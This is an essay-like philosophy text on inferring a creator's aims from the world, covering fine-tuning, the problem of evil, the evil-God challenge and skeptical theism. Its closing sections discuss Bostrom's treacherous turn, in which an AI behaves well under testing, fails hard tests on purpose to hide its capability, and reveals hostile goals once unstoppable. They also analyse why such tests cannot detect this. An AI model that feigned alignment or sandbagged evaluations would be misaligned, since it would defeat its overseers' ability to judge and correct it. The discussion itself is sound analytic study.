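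Schnall examines a different difficulty, raised by Sober. A fisherman whose net can't hold fish under ten inches will catch only longer fish, so his catch doesn't show that the lake has no small ones. Likewise, living observers could never have found physical constants that rule out life. Defenders of the fine-tuning argument answer with the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Sober at first denied that the prisoner could argue this from likelihoods. He later changed his mind, but still held that fine-tuning is different.

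Schnall doubts that the difference holds and thinks the fine-tuning argument survives the objection. But the prisoner does have one advantage over the cosmologist, because he knows that marksmen who wanted to spare him would miss. As Schnall points out, nobody has data on what percentage of designed universes are fine-tuned.

Even a successful fine-tuning argument would reveal little about the designer's character, because a designer who wanted creatures to harm would need the same physical constants as one who wanted creatures to befriend. Robin Collins, who defends the argument, claims only that fine-tuning is significant evidence for theism, not that it shows theism to be likely. Paul Draper objects that Collins relies on the general fact that intelligent life exists. More specific facts about that life, including how much it suffers, might count against theism.

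### Checking an assumption about aims

A reader can check an argument of this kind by listing all its assumptions about the creator's aims and abilities, then asking whether anyone settled on each one before looking at the outcome, and on what grounds.

| Assumption | Grounds apart from the outcome |
|---|---|
| The disc's maker could drill stone and liked regular patterns | Other finds from the same people |
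| The eye's designer wanted eyes like ours | None |
| The panda's designer would have wanted an efficient thumb | Experience of human engineers, whom the designer may not resemble |
| A good God would value intelligent life | A view about what is good |

Making an assumption about a creator before seeing the outcome isn't enough to justify it. Somebody could announce, before looking at anything, that the designer loves purple, and have no basis for saying so. An assumption made after seeing the outcome can still be justified, since everyone who has thought about God's aims already knew that living things exist. For a late assumption, the reader can ask whether a person who accepted the grounds for it, but hadn't heard of the outcome, would have assumed the same thing. The archaeologist's colleagues would have expected drilled stone before she found the disc. Probably nobody reasoning from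 God's goodness alone would have expected minds to need bodies, let alone constants to have particular values.

When an assumption about what a creator would want has no independent grounds, the reader can replace it with others that are no worse supported and repeat the calculation, varying the assumptions behind rival hypotheses just as freely. If the panda's thumb counts against design when we assume a designer who wanted efficient thumbs, but in favor when we assume one who enjoyed improvising, we can't use the thumb to determine which designer to believe in, or whether there was one.

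## Weighing suffering as evidence of a creator's character

Nobody knows what a designer would want from a panda's thumb, but it seems easier to say what a good creator would want for creatures that can suffer. A good creator cares about their suffering by definition, and a malicious one wants it, so each hypothesis includes an aim. Neither hypothesis specifies what else the creator wants or what the creator can do, and much of the dispute over the problem of evil is about those two things.

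The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* distinguishes logical arguments from evidential ones. Logical arguments are meant to prove that God could not exist in a world that contains evil, while evidential arguments are meant to show that, leaving aside any evidence in God's favor, an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being is unlikely to have made the world.

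### Hume's four hypotheses

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo grants that suffering may be consistent with a perfectly good and powerful God, but denies that anyone could infer such a God from the world. He imagines a person of limited understanding who is sure, before seeing the world, that a very good, wise and powerful being made it. This person would expect a much happier place than ours. He might be disappointed when he saw our world but keep his belief, since he knows there could be reasons for the suffering that he can't grasp. Someone who arrived without that belief would find no grounds for adopting it.

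The two visitors have different priors. Suffering is consistent with a good creator if there is any chance that such a creator's world would contain it. It is evidence for a good creator only if it is more probable given that creator than given the alternatives.

Philo also describes a badly planned house, full of noise, darkness and tiring stairs. The architect might argue that changing any single part would make things worse. That could be true, Philo says, but an architect with skill and good intentions could have planned the whole house better.

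Philo then lists four hypotheses about the causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. He thinks the mixture of happiness and misery can't establish either of the first two. He rejects the third because the laws of nature are uniform, and a struggle between a good power and an evil one should have left some trace. He considers the fourth, indifference, by far the most probable. On this view, whatever produced the world no more prefers good to ill than heat to cold.

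His reason for rejecting the third hypothesis is strongest against the idea of two warring gods. A single creator with mixed motives, fond of its creatures but also amused by their troubles, could still have made steady laws.

### Rowe's argument

William Rowe's *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism* (1979) contains the best-known evidential argument. In slightly simplified form, it has two premises and a conclusion:

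1. There is intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or permitting something equally bad or worse.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless doing so would lose a greater good or permit something equally bad or worse.
3. Therefore, no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being exists.

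The conclusion follows if both premises are true. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) recalls his example for the first premise, a fawn that is horribly burned in a fire started by lightning and suffers for five days before it dies. The fawn is imaginary, but the argument relies on real outcomes, because everyone knows that forest fires burn animals. Such deaths often happen with nobody there to learn from them or help.

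Rowe argues that the fawn's suffering appears to serve no purpose, though he doesn't claim to know that it serves none. Even if it did serve one, he finds it hard to believe that all the intense suffering in the world serves a purpose that an all-powerful being couldn't achieve another way. Skeptical theists deny that our failure to see a reason is good evidence that there is none.

We can't strengthen Rowe's point by multiplying probabilities across cases of suffering, because the cases aren't independent. If they were, and each of 1,000 cases had a 0.99 chance of being necessary for some greater good, the chance that all were necessary would be about 0.00004. But if a good, all-powerful God exists and the second premise is true, every case is necessary, so learning that one was would make it more likely that the others were too.

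Most theists accept something like the second premise, though the philosopher Peter van Inwagen does not. Suppose God has a good reason to leave the world somewhat dangerous. There may be no smallest amount of suffering that would serve that purpose, just as no exact number of days makes a prison sentence long enough to deter. God would then have to permit some suffering that wasn't strictly needed, wherever God drew the line.

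Rowe allows that a theist can reverse the argument by starting from the existence of God, keeping the second premise and concluding that the first is false. Whether this is reasonable depends on the theist's other grounds for believing in God. Rowe thought some theists had good enough grounds for their belief to be rational, though he believed they were wrong, and he called this position friendly atheism.

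### Draper's comparison of likelihoods

In *Pain and Pleasure* (1989), Paul Draper compares theism with what he calls the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that no benevolent or malevolent nonhuman being shaped the nature or condition of sentient creatures on Earth. This could be true because there is no creator or because there is one that doesn't care. The comparison lets Draper avoid having to say whether any particular suffering is pointless.

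Draper asks whether the pattern of pain and pleasure is more probable if a good God exists or if nobody designed it with creatures' welfare in mind. Much of the pattern has an obvious biological use. Burns hurt, so animals avoid fire, and eating and sex are pleasant. If nobody designed pain and pleasure for creatures' welfare, we would expect them mostly to help creatures survive and reproduce, as lungs and claws do. A good God would see pain as bad in itself and would need a moral reason to permit it. It would be a surprising coincidence if those reasons led to nearly the same pattern as biological usefulness.

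Some pain has no known use, such as the pain of a fawn that can no longer escape. The hypothesis of indifference also predicts this, because there is no reason to expect a pain system that evolved to protect animals to switch off when it can no longer protect them.

Draper divides the evidence into three parts but doesn't put numbers on them, so the numbers below are invented. The probabilities in the second and third rows assume the rows above them.

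| Observation | Probability given indifference | Probability given a good God |
|---|---|---|
| People feel pain and pleasure that is biologically useful | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| So do animals that can't make moral choices | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| People and animals also feel pain and pleasure with no known biological use | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The pattern is ten times as probable given indifference. How much that should change someone's mind depends on where they start. If these are the only two hypotheses, the results are:

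| Prior for a good God | Posterior for a good God |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

Hume's first visitor could therefore accept all of Draper's likelihoods and remain a fairly confident believer. Draper claims only that theism is improbable if the rest of the evidence doesn't favor it.

Some of that other evidence may favor a good God. Pain and pleasure require conscious creatures, and Page and Baker-Hytch argue in *Meeting the evil god challenge* that a good God would very probably create some. If conscious creatures were five times as probable given a good God as given indifference, the combined evidence would favor indifference by only two to one, and a person who started with a probability of 0.5 for a good God would end at 0.33. This factor of five is as open to dispute as the earlier factor of ten.

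The comparison can also include all four of Hume's hypotheses. Suppose that each has a prior of 0.25 and that a perfectly malicious creator would be as unlikely as a perfectly good one to produce the pattern we see.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the pattern | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly good | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Perfectly malicious | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Mixed | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 0.67 |

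*Skeptical Demonism* concludes that if the mixture of good and ill is less likely given a perfectly good or perfectly malicious creator than given an indifferent one, that is a reason not to accept either of the first two hypotheses. It doesn't oblige anyone to accept that the creator is indifferent, since they could still suspend judgment.

### The evil God challenge

The calculation treated the malicious creator exactly like the good one, and some philosophers think that is right. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, points out that theists usually dismiss the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly evil god because the world contains too much good. He asks why the world's evil isn't an equally strong reason to dismiss a wholly good god. Law doesn't believe in the evil god, but he wants theists to explain why belief in a good one is significantly more reasonable.

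A theist may answer that God has reasons to permit evil. But a defender of the evil god can offer similar excuses for the good:

| Excuse for the good God | Excuse for the evil God |
|---|---|
| Freely chosen kindness is so valuable that it is worth the risk of cruelty | Freely chosen cruelty is so terrible that it is worth the risk of kindness |
| Hardship lets people develop courage and compassion | Happiness and love give people something to lose |
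| Regular laws of nature let people plan to help each other | Regular laws of nature let people plan to hurt each other |

*The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge* (John Collins, 2026) sketches how an evil God could regard freedom as a great harm to people, because it makes them guilty of what they do and deserving of punishment.

According to Law, most people find the excuses for an evil God funny. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that they don't, and that the theists they have asked often don't either. Somebody who gives some weight to the excuses for a good God has no reason to find the parallel excuses for an evil God absurd. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) goes further and argues that the good in the world doesn't refute an evil God, which removes one of the challenge's premises. Theists who accept this argument can no longer cite sunsets and happy families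 as evidence that the creator isn't evil.

### Does the symmetry hold?

Defenders of a good God look for what Gel calls a "symmetry breaker", something that favors a good God and has no equally strong counterpart for an evil one. In his book *Defeating the evil-God challenge* (2024), Symes argues that it is more reasonable to attribute goodness to God than evil. Page and Baker-Hytch look for symmetry breakers in the balance of good and evil, in the priors and in the likelihoods.

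If the world contains far more good than evil, the good counts more heavily against an evil God than the evil does against a good one. Law answers that people disagree about the balance and that such subjective estimates carry little weight. Page and Baker-Hytch object that he relies on a similar estimate himself when he says there is obviously too much good for an evil God to exist. They think people who find that obvious will often find it just as obvious that there is more good than evil.

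The challenger could avoid estimating the balance of pleasure and suffering by making the evil God's aim more specific. A god who wanted above all to inflict as much pain as possible on every creature at every moment would not have permitted any pleasure. But the matching good god would want everyone to have as much pleasure as possible at every moment, and most theists don't believe in that god. The existence of pain therefore refutes the matching good god without refuting theirs.

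Page and Baker-Hytch also argue that an evil God has a lower prior because several theories about goodness rule it out. If at least one of these theories is true with probability n, the evil God's probability can't be higher than 1 − n. One is the privation theory, which holds that evil is only the absence of a good that ought to be present, as blindness is the absence of sight. On that theory, nothing could be both wholly evil and the ultimate source of everything. Other theories define goodness by God's will or character, so God would count as good whatever God was like.

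Collins tries to parody the arguments for the privation theory, which holds that evil is merely a lack of good. Augustine, for example, observed that when a sick body recovers, the disease doesn't go elsewhere, and concluded that disease is merely a lack of health. But health doesn't go elsewhere when a person falls ill, so the same reasoning would make health merely a lack of disease. Collins finds that most of the arguments have an equally plausible parody, which concludes that good is merely a lack of evil. David Oderberg's argument, which treats goodness as the fulfillment of a thing's nature, is harder to parody. Collins thinks it fails to explain why pain is bad in itself, and he sketches a way to make it compatible with a perfectly evil god.

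Some of these theories make less difference to working out what a creator wants than they seem to. If goodness is whatever God wills, a God who wills torture doesn't count as evil, but the creatures are still tortured, and the theory doesn't make such a God any less probable.

Page and Baker-Hytch mention another theory that does bear on the creator's objectives, which holds that nobody can want something, all things considered, without believing it to be good. If so, an all-knowing creator would never want what is bad, because it would never be mistaken about what is good. Spite and self-destruction look like counterexamples, since people seem to want things they know are bad. Someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.5 would have to limit an all-knowing, malicious creator to the other 0.5, where the theory is false. The resulting asymmetry is small. If an evil God has a probability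 of one in a million, doubling that for a good God gives only two in a million.

Page and Baker-Hytch look for a difference in the likelihoods by asking whether a good or an evil God would be more likely to make conscious creatures at all. They imagine a dinner that either Derek or Laura cooked. If it contains meat that took a lot of preparation, and Laura hates preparing meat, Derek probably made it. They argue that a good God would want to create because goodness tends to spread and a loving being wants others to love, whereas a wholly evil God might be so hateful that it hates even itself and prefers to sulk alone.

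If a good God would create conscious creatures with probability 0.9 and an evil one with probability 0.3, the creatures' existence favors the good God by three to one. But the 0.3 depends on a guess about the evil God's psychology. An evil God could just as well be pleased with itself and want victims, which would give it nearly as much reason to create as a good one. Sober would ask what independent evidence supports either guess, and what we know about human bullies supports both.

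### What a theodicy adds

A theodicy is an explanation of why a good God would permit evil. Each one adds a claim about God's aims, or about what limits even God. Draper handles such claims with a rule from probability theory. With E for the pattern of pain and pleasure, G for a good God and T for the theodicy, the rule is:

P(E given G) = P(T given G) × P(E given G and T) + P(not T given G) × P(E given G and not T)

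Suppose a theodicy has a probability of 0.3 if there is a good God, and would, if true, raise the likelihood of the pattern from 0.02 to 0.1. The likelihood of the pattern given a good God is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044. A person who started at 0.5 between a good God and indifference would end with a probability of 0.18 for a good God, instead of 0.09. Using 0.1 as the likelihood would give 0.33, but that treats the theodicy as certain.

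A theodicy can fail because it is improbable itself or because it leaves the suffering we observe improbable. "God wanted exactly this much suffering, in exactly these places" fits the evidence perfectly but has a very low prior probability. "God wants people to be happy" is very probable given a good God, but it doesn't help explain suffering.

According to the free will theodicy, God wants creatures to choose freely between right and wrong, and even God can't guarantee they will always choose rightly. The first claim has some support apart from the existence of evil, because most people value making their own choices. The second is more doubtful. The philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why an all-powerful God couldn't have made people who always freely choose the good. Defenders answer that a choice God had guaranteed wouldn't be free. Someone who thinks a choice can be both free and fully determined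 by earlier causes should find this answer unconvincing and give the theodicy a low probability.

If the claim about free will is true, it makes murder and war much less surprising, but it doesn't explain the fawn's suffering. Rowe points out that fawns aren't thought to have free will, and lightning doesn't have it either. Some theists have suggested that fallen angels cause natural disasters by misusing their own freedom. That would extend the explanation to forest fires, but it requires another assumption with little independent support.

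Free will also doesn't explain why God lets people carry out so much of the harm they choose. A police officer who stops a stabbing doesn't take away the attacker's freedom to decide to stab someone. A defender of the free will explanation can reply that choices would lose their seriousness if God blocked every serious harm, but it is less clear that blocking one in ten would have that effect.

John Hick, the philosopher best known for explaining suffering as a means of developing character, held that God made people immature and put them in a difficult world so that they could become better through their own efforts. Parents do something similar when they let children struggle with things the parents could easily do for them. Hick's argument assumes that courage a person has earned is more valuable than courage God could have given them from the start, and valuable enough to justify the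 harm to others involved in earning it.

Such a God would make a world with danger and disappointment in it, so the theodicy raises the likelihood of moderate hardship. But it also leads us to expect suffering in amounts that people can learn from, and a child who dies of a painful disease at two has no time to learn. Animals also suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were people, without having characters to improve. For evidence of this kind, P(E given G and T) in the rule above could be even lower than P(E given G and not T), and the theodicy would then strengthen the evidence against God.

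Hick answered that suffering has to look undeserved and excessive, because nobody would pity people who were obviously getting what was good for them. He also relied on an afterlife in which everyone can finish growing, which would make an early death less of an objection. But Hume's objection to inferring an afterlife from God's goodness applies here too.

Richard Swinburne and other philosophers have defended God by arguing that people can act responsibly only if they can learn what their actions will do, which requires a world that follows regular laws. In such a world, a fire that cooks food will also burn a hand. Most of this argument is hard to deny, since planning does depend on regularity. But the defense also requires that no other set of laws, and no occasional exception, would have been better overall, and that claim is harder to defend.

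This theodicy covers earthquakes, diseases and the fawn, which the other two have trouble with. Philo objects in the *Dialogues* that God could make small changes without disturbing anyone's plans. God could always keep a good ruler healthy, or always give a fair wind to a fleet on a useful mission. Nobody would notice, because weather and health already vary for reasons people can't trace. Regular laws also don't seem to require that an animal keep feeling pain when it has no hope of escape. Philo suggests that a drop in pleasure, rather than pain, could have led creatures to avoid danger.

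We would also expect regular laws from an indifferent creator, or from no creator. The theodicy can make suffering less improbable given a good God, but the regularity itself doesn't favor a good God over either alternative.

A theist can combine the three explanations, using free will to explain cruelty, character building to explain hardship, and regular laws to explain disasters. The combination explains more than any of them alone, but it is less probable because it makes more claims. The claims support each other a little, since a God who wanted people to choose freely would also have a reason to want regular laws.

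### Limiting the creator's power

Process theology, which grew out of the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, explains suffering by limiting the creator's power. David Ray Griffin, one of its main defenders, argues that God can persuade but can't compel, because everything that exists has some power of its own. He considers this a basic feature of reality that God didn't choose and can't suspend. In his account, God gradually draws things toward better possibilities, and creatures complex enough for great happiness must also be capable of great suffering.

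A God of limited power might want to save the fawn in Rowe's example but be unable to put out the fire. Rowe's argument doesn't count against this God, because its conclusion is only that no *all-powerful* good being exists, which process theologians already believe. Suffering is much more likely if God's power is limited than if God is all-powerful, even without assuming that any of the suffering was worth permitting.

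But the hypothesis of a limited God is a rival to traditional theism, so its success doesn't make an all-powerful God more probable. Suppose an observer starts with probabilities of 0.45 for an all-powerful good God, 0.05 for a limited good God and 0.5 for indifference, and puts the likelihoods of the pattern of pain and pleasure at 0.02, 0.15 and 0.2. The posteriors are about 0.08, 0.06 and 0.86. The limited God started out nine times less probable than the all-powerful one and is now almost as probable, mostly because the all-powerful God's probability fell so much.

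The prior probability of a limited God should depend on whether there are reasons to think God's power is limited, apart from the wish to excuse God. Griffin thinks there are, since he holds on general philosophical grounds that nothing could exist without some power of its own. A critic can object that a God too weak to put out a forest fire seems unlikely to have created the laws of physics. If so, the fine-tuning that theists cite as evidence would favor an all-powerful God over a limited one.

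Cleanthes, another character in the *Dialogues*, had proposed a creator who is benevolent but limited by necessity. Philo replied, as he had about the all-powerful God, that such a being might be consistent with the world but that nobody could infer it from the world. A weak creator could leave behind a mixture of happiness and misery whether it loved us or hated us, because it couldn't prevent the part it didn't want. The less control an observer assumes a creator had, the less they can infer from the result about what the creator wanted.

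## Allowing for reasons the observer cannot see

A creator may have reasons that an observer can't see. Rowe searched for a reason that would justify God in letting a fawn burn, found none, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Such inferences are often sound. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there isn't one, because a car would be easy to see. Skeptical theists think that God's reasons would be hard for us to see even if they existed.

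### Wykstra's condition

Wykstra (1984) proposed in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* that failing to see something supports the claim that it isn't there only if we can reasonably believe we would probably have seen it if it were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and announces that it carries no viruses or bacteria. A contaminated needle would have looked the same, so the doctor has no grounds for the announcement. Rowe's argument depends on whether a good that justified the fawn's suffering would be "seeable", as a passage quoted in *Evidential Arguments from Evil* puts it.

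Suppose an observer assigns a 0.5 probability to there being a reason, then looks for one and finds nothing. If there is no reason, the observer is certain to find nothing. If there is one and the observer has a 0.9 chance of noticing it, the probability of finding nothing is 0.1. The probability that a reason exists therefore falls to (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.09. If the chance of noticing it is 0.05 instead, the probability falls only to about 0.49.

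| Chance of noticing a real reason | Probability that one exists, after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

If an observer looks for a reason and finds none, that is some evidence that there is no reason, unless the observer had no chance of noticing one. In 1984 Wykstra claimed that suffering is no evidence for atheism. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by 1996 he was calling this claim "reckless". He accepted that suffering is significant evidence for atheism if we set aside any evidence for God, but not enough to justify an agnostic in becoming an atheist.

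Critics also found a fault in the wording of the condition. If a day care center reports that a child has slept at every nap time for three months, the parents can reasonably infer that the child will sleep today. But the record would be the same if the child stayed awake today, so the inference seems to fail the condition. Wykstra and Perrine therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. They argue that for evidence to move someone from agnosticism to belief, it must have a probability below 0.5 if the belief is false. In the table, that requires a better than even chance of noticing a real reason.

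### Would we notice God's reasons?

Skeptical theists mostly argue by analogy that humans would be unlikely to see God's reasons. A baby can't understand its parents' plans, and the more intelligent and farsighted the parents are, the more those plans concern a future that the baby can't imagine. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't see how a particular move helps.

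Rowe argued that the first analogy supports the opposite conclusion. Loving parents whose child needs painful treatment stay and comfort the child, even if they can't explain why the treatment is needed. We would expect a loving God to do the same, yet many people suffer without any sign of God's presence. Skeptical theists answer that God may also have a hidden reason for staying silent. That is possible, but a God who withholds both the reasons and the comfort is much less like a parent.

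The analogies also assume that the superior mind exists and means well. The beginner knows from the other player's many wins that she is a grandmaster. If a stranger made the same baffling move, the beginner couldn't tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder. The analogies support the claim that if a good God exists, God's reasons would often be hard to see, but they don't make it more probable that a good God exists.

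A critic might grant that each unexplained evil is weak evidence but point out that there are a great many. Perrine and Wykstra reply that evidence of one kind doesn't keep accumulating. Sunrises count against the theory that the Earth circles the Sun while always keeping the same side toward it, but no matter how many we see, they don't count against the theory that the Earth also spins.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 to there being no God, 0.25 to a God who lets us see the reason for half of all evils, and 0.25 to a God who lets us see the reason for none.

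| Unexplained evils so far | Open God | Hidden God | Either God |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The evils soon rule out the open God, and further evils then don't change the probabilities. The result depends on how the observer divided the initial probability between the open God and the hidden one. An observer who gave 0.45 to the open God and 0.05 to the hidden one would end with a probability of only 0.09 that God exists.

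### Unfamiliar goods

The philosopher Michael Bergmann defends skeptical theism by arguing that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. He makes the same claim about possible evils, and about which goods require God to permit which evils. He does not estimate our chance of noticing God's reasons.

The problem is sampling. A gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about when all hot peppers flower. We didn't pick the goods we know of at random, and we have no idea how many others there may be. So even if none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, we can't infer that no good would. Bergmann claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is representative. He thinks atheists should accept this too.

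Unlike Wykstra's condition, this form of skepticism also applies to Draper's comparison, which didn't depend on a search for God's reasons. A skeptical theist can reply that nobody can estimate how probable the pattern of pain and pleasure is given a good God. Peter van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, God could not have made higher creatures without either a pattern of suffering much like ours or a massively irregular world. To accept Draper's comparison, we would have to be able to say that this limit is not very probable if God exists.

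Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, argues that this reply proves too much. Suppose the prior for a good God is 0.5 and the pattern has a probability of 0.2 given indifference. If its probability given a good God could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior for a good God could be anything from 0 to 0.83. Climenhaga concludes that a person in that position should be agnostic, since they have no grounds for either rejecting God or believing in God. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (2025) accepts this argument and recommends that skeptical theists admit we can estimate how probable the world's evils are as a whole, and use their doubts only against arguments from single evils. That would still answer Rowe's argument about the fawn, but it gives up the reply to Draper.

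### Whether the doubt can stay in one place

Believers who say they can't tell what God would permit often claim to know what God would create. Oppy (2005), in *Review of Reason for the Hope Within*, finds both claims in one book by Christian philosophers. In one chapter, Robin Collins argues from the value of intelligent life that fine-tuning is not improbable if God exists. In another, Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that we have good reason to doubt that we would see God's reasons for permitting so much evil. Oppy grants that the value of intelligent life would give God some reason to create it, but the badness of horrendous suffering would also give God some reason to prevent it. He asks why we should trust our judgment of what God would do, all things considered, in only one of these cases.

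Lovering (2009), in *On what god would do*, turns this into a choice among three positions:

| Position | Can we know what God would do? | Problem for the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Skeptical Theism | Never | Every positive argument for God fails |
| Broad Epistemic Theism | Always | The main reply to the argument from evil is lost |
| Narrow Skeptical Theism | Sometimes | Someone must explain why we can know in some cases but not in others |

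Most skeptical theists hold the third position. Lovering considers a principle that might support it, that we are ignorant only where the answer depends on what is good, all things considered. But this principle also covers fine-tuning, since Collins argues from the goodness of intelligent life. Lovering can't think of a case it wouldn't cover, because whatever God does has to be compatible with God's goodness.

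His case against the first position is weaker. He shows that every argument for God implies something about what God would do. If God exists and some cars are green, for instance, then God allows green cars. But a consequence of an argument isn't one of its premises. Someone who proved that the universe has a divine cause would learn from the proof that God was willing to cause it, without needing to know that beforehand. The objection works against arguments that compare likelihoods, such as the fine-tuning argument, because they start from an estimate of what God would do.

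*Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly* (Donahue, 2024) tests the leading versions of skeptical theism one at a time and finds that all but one undermine the fine-tuning argument. If Bergmann is right, for example, there may be unknown goods that outweigh the value of conscious life, and a God who saw them might have made something else. The exception is Kirk Durston's argument about the complexity of history. If Winston Churchill's mother had lain in a slightly different position on the night of his conception, he would never have existed, and the Second World War would probably have gone differently. Nobody could have known this at the time, and Durston argues that we are no better at judging what would have followed if God had prevented some particular evil.

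Donahue argues that this uncertainty about particular events doesn't undermine a more general judgment. God could surely have found at least one world in which free creatures do more good than harm, and for all we know, ours is such a world. This is the kind of principled distinction Lovering asked for. But an all-powerful God who prevented one evil could also deal with the consequences of preventing it, so Durston has to add that God can't control what free people would do next. Donahue also concedes that the exception fails if we can't leave evidence of unknown likelihood out of the calculation, the issue Climenhaga raises.

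### Moral decisions

Critics such as Scott Sehon argue that skeptical theism would leave anyone who accepted it unable to make moral decisions. Suppose a skeptical theist sees a toddler fall into a pond. As a theist, she believes that God permits suffering only for a good reason. As a skeptic, she thinks that her failure to see a reason for this drowning is no evidence that there is none. So for all she knows, pulling the toddler out would prevent some greater good.

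One reply is that nobody knows all the consequences of an action. Howard-Snyder presents this as a dilemma for the critic of skeptical theism. If our duties depend on every consequence, we are all already in doubt about what they are. If they depend only on things we can know, skeptical theism doesn't affect them.

Most people can ignore the unknown consequences of a rescue because, as far as they know, these are as likely to be good as bad. But the theist has a reason to think that the unknown considerations favor whatever God allows to happen.

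A better reply uses Wykstra's distinction between a good that requires an evil and a good that requires only that God permit the evil. Parents who let a child neglect her homework so that she can learn responsibility need her to be free to get a bad grade, but they don't need her to get one. Similarly, God might leave the toddler's fate to a passerby because it is valuable for people to be able to save each other. That good doesn't require the toddler to drown, so it gives the passerby no reason to hold back. This reply works only where somebody is there to help, so it doesn't explain the fawn's suffering.

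Other skeptical theists say that God has commanded people to prevent suffering. They then have to know what God commands, which depends on whether they can trust what God tells them.

### Trusting what a creator says

Revelation would be a creator's own account of what it wants. It is good evidence only if a creator with other aims would be less likely to give the same account. Critics object that skeptical theists can't rule out that God has a hidden reason to deceive us, perhaps about the age of the Earth or life after death.

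For ordinary beliefs, skeptical theists can answer that people don't have to rule out every possible deception before trusting their senses. This answer is less convincing for beliefs about the afterlife, because many religions hold that people know about it only because God told them.

God's commands raise a similar problem. Religious texts contain many commands that most believers don't follow, such as the one against cooking a goat in its mother's milk. A believer who decides that such a command can't really be God's, because God would have no reason to give it, is making a noseeum inference like Rowe's.

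In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg argues that the vast amount of evil nobody can explain, together with the Christian God's record of deceiving people about future events, casts doubt on God's word. He argues that skeptical theism isn't the source of this doubt. If he is right, theists can't restore their trust in revelation just by giving up skeptical theism.

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) concludes that AI couldn't overcome the human limits that skeptical theists appeal to, which suggests that we couldn't bypass revelation by asking a more capable mind what the suffering is for. An AI able to trace how all the world's goods and evils depend on each other would probably be as opaque to us as the world itself. We could test it on questions we can already answer, but we have no confirmed examples of pointless or justified evils. The paper adds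 that a correct verdict wouldn't be enough, because people would need to understand God's reasons as part of a relationship with God.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal and could easily drive humanity to extinction while pursuing it. He adds that testing the system in many simulated situations in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, would not establish that it is safe. An unfriendly system that was intelligent enough would realize that behaving well was the best way to get out. It would reveal its goals only once people were too weak to stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it was.

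Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this reply with skeptical theism:

| | Problem of evil | Testing a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Suffering with no apparent purpose | Good behavior in every test |
| Tempting inference | The suffering has no purpose | The system is benevolent |
| Why the inference may fail | God may have reasons we can't see | The system may have plans we can't see |

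He notes three differences. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as possible, not just far more so than people. God also made everything, so everything is evidence of what God wants, while testers see only what a system does while it is confined. And skeptical theists doubt that what looks evil really is, while Bostrom has that doubt about what looks good.

Wykstra's condition applies unchanged to the tests. Good behavior is strong evidence of benevolence only if a hostile system would probably have behaved differently. Starting from even odds, a clean record raises the probability of benevolence to 0.91 if a hostile system had a 0.9 chance of misbehaving, but only to 0.51 if that chance was 0.05.

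The analogy is imperfect in a way that affects these numbers. Skeptical theists don't say what God's hidden reason is, and their position depends on our having no idea. But Bostrom describes a particular motive for deception and explains why a hostile system would have it. To act on that motive, the system must be able to plan, must suspect that people are testing it, and must expect to gain by waiting. A chess program that can't represent its testers, for example, can't be deceiving them. An observer can look for these conditions and estimate how probable the deception is, and researchers have since run relevant experiments on AI models.

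More tests of the same kind won't settle whether the system is benevolent, though. Suppose it is benevolent with probability 0.5, hostile and careless with probability 0.4, and hostile and strategic with probability 0.1. The careless kind passes each test half the time, and the other two always pass. After ten passes, the careless kind is almost ruled out, the probability of benevolence has risen to 0.83, and the probability that the system is hostile and strategic has risen from 0.1 to 0.17. Further passes will barely change these numbers, because these tests can't distinguish the benevolent kind from the strategic kind.

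Danaher offers two possible conclusions without choosing between them. The first is that Bostrom's argument leads to absurdity. If a system can hide its intelligence, then for all we know Google's self-driving car or IBM's question-answering computer Watson was already waiting for its chance. Danaher compares this to Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, a point everyone rightly ignores in daily life. On this view, people should drop the far-fetched scenarios and rely on cautious testing, which has worked well so far.

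Past behavior is a poor guide when an agent with the opposite aims would have had a reason to behave the same way. Past sunrises don't raise this problem, because the sun isn't trying to win our trust. We can also suspect a system that can plan and deceive without suspecting Watson, whose engineers had other evidence of what it could do.

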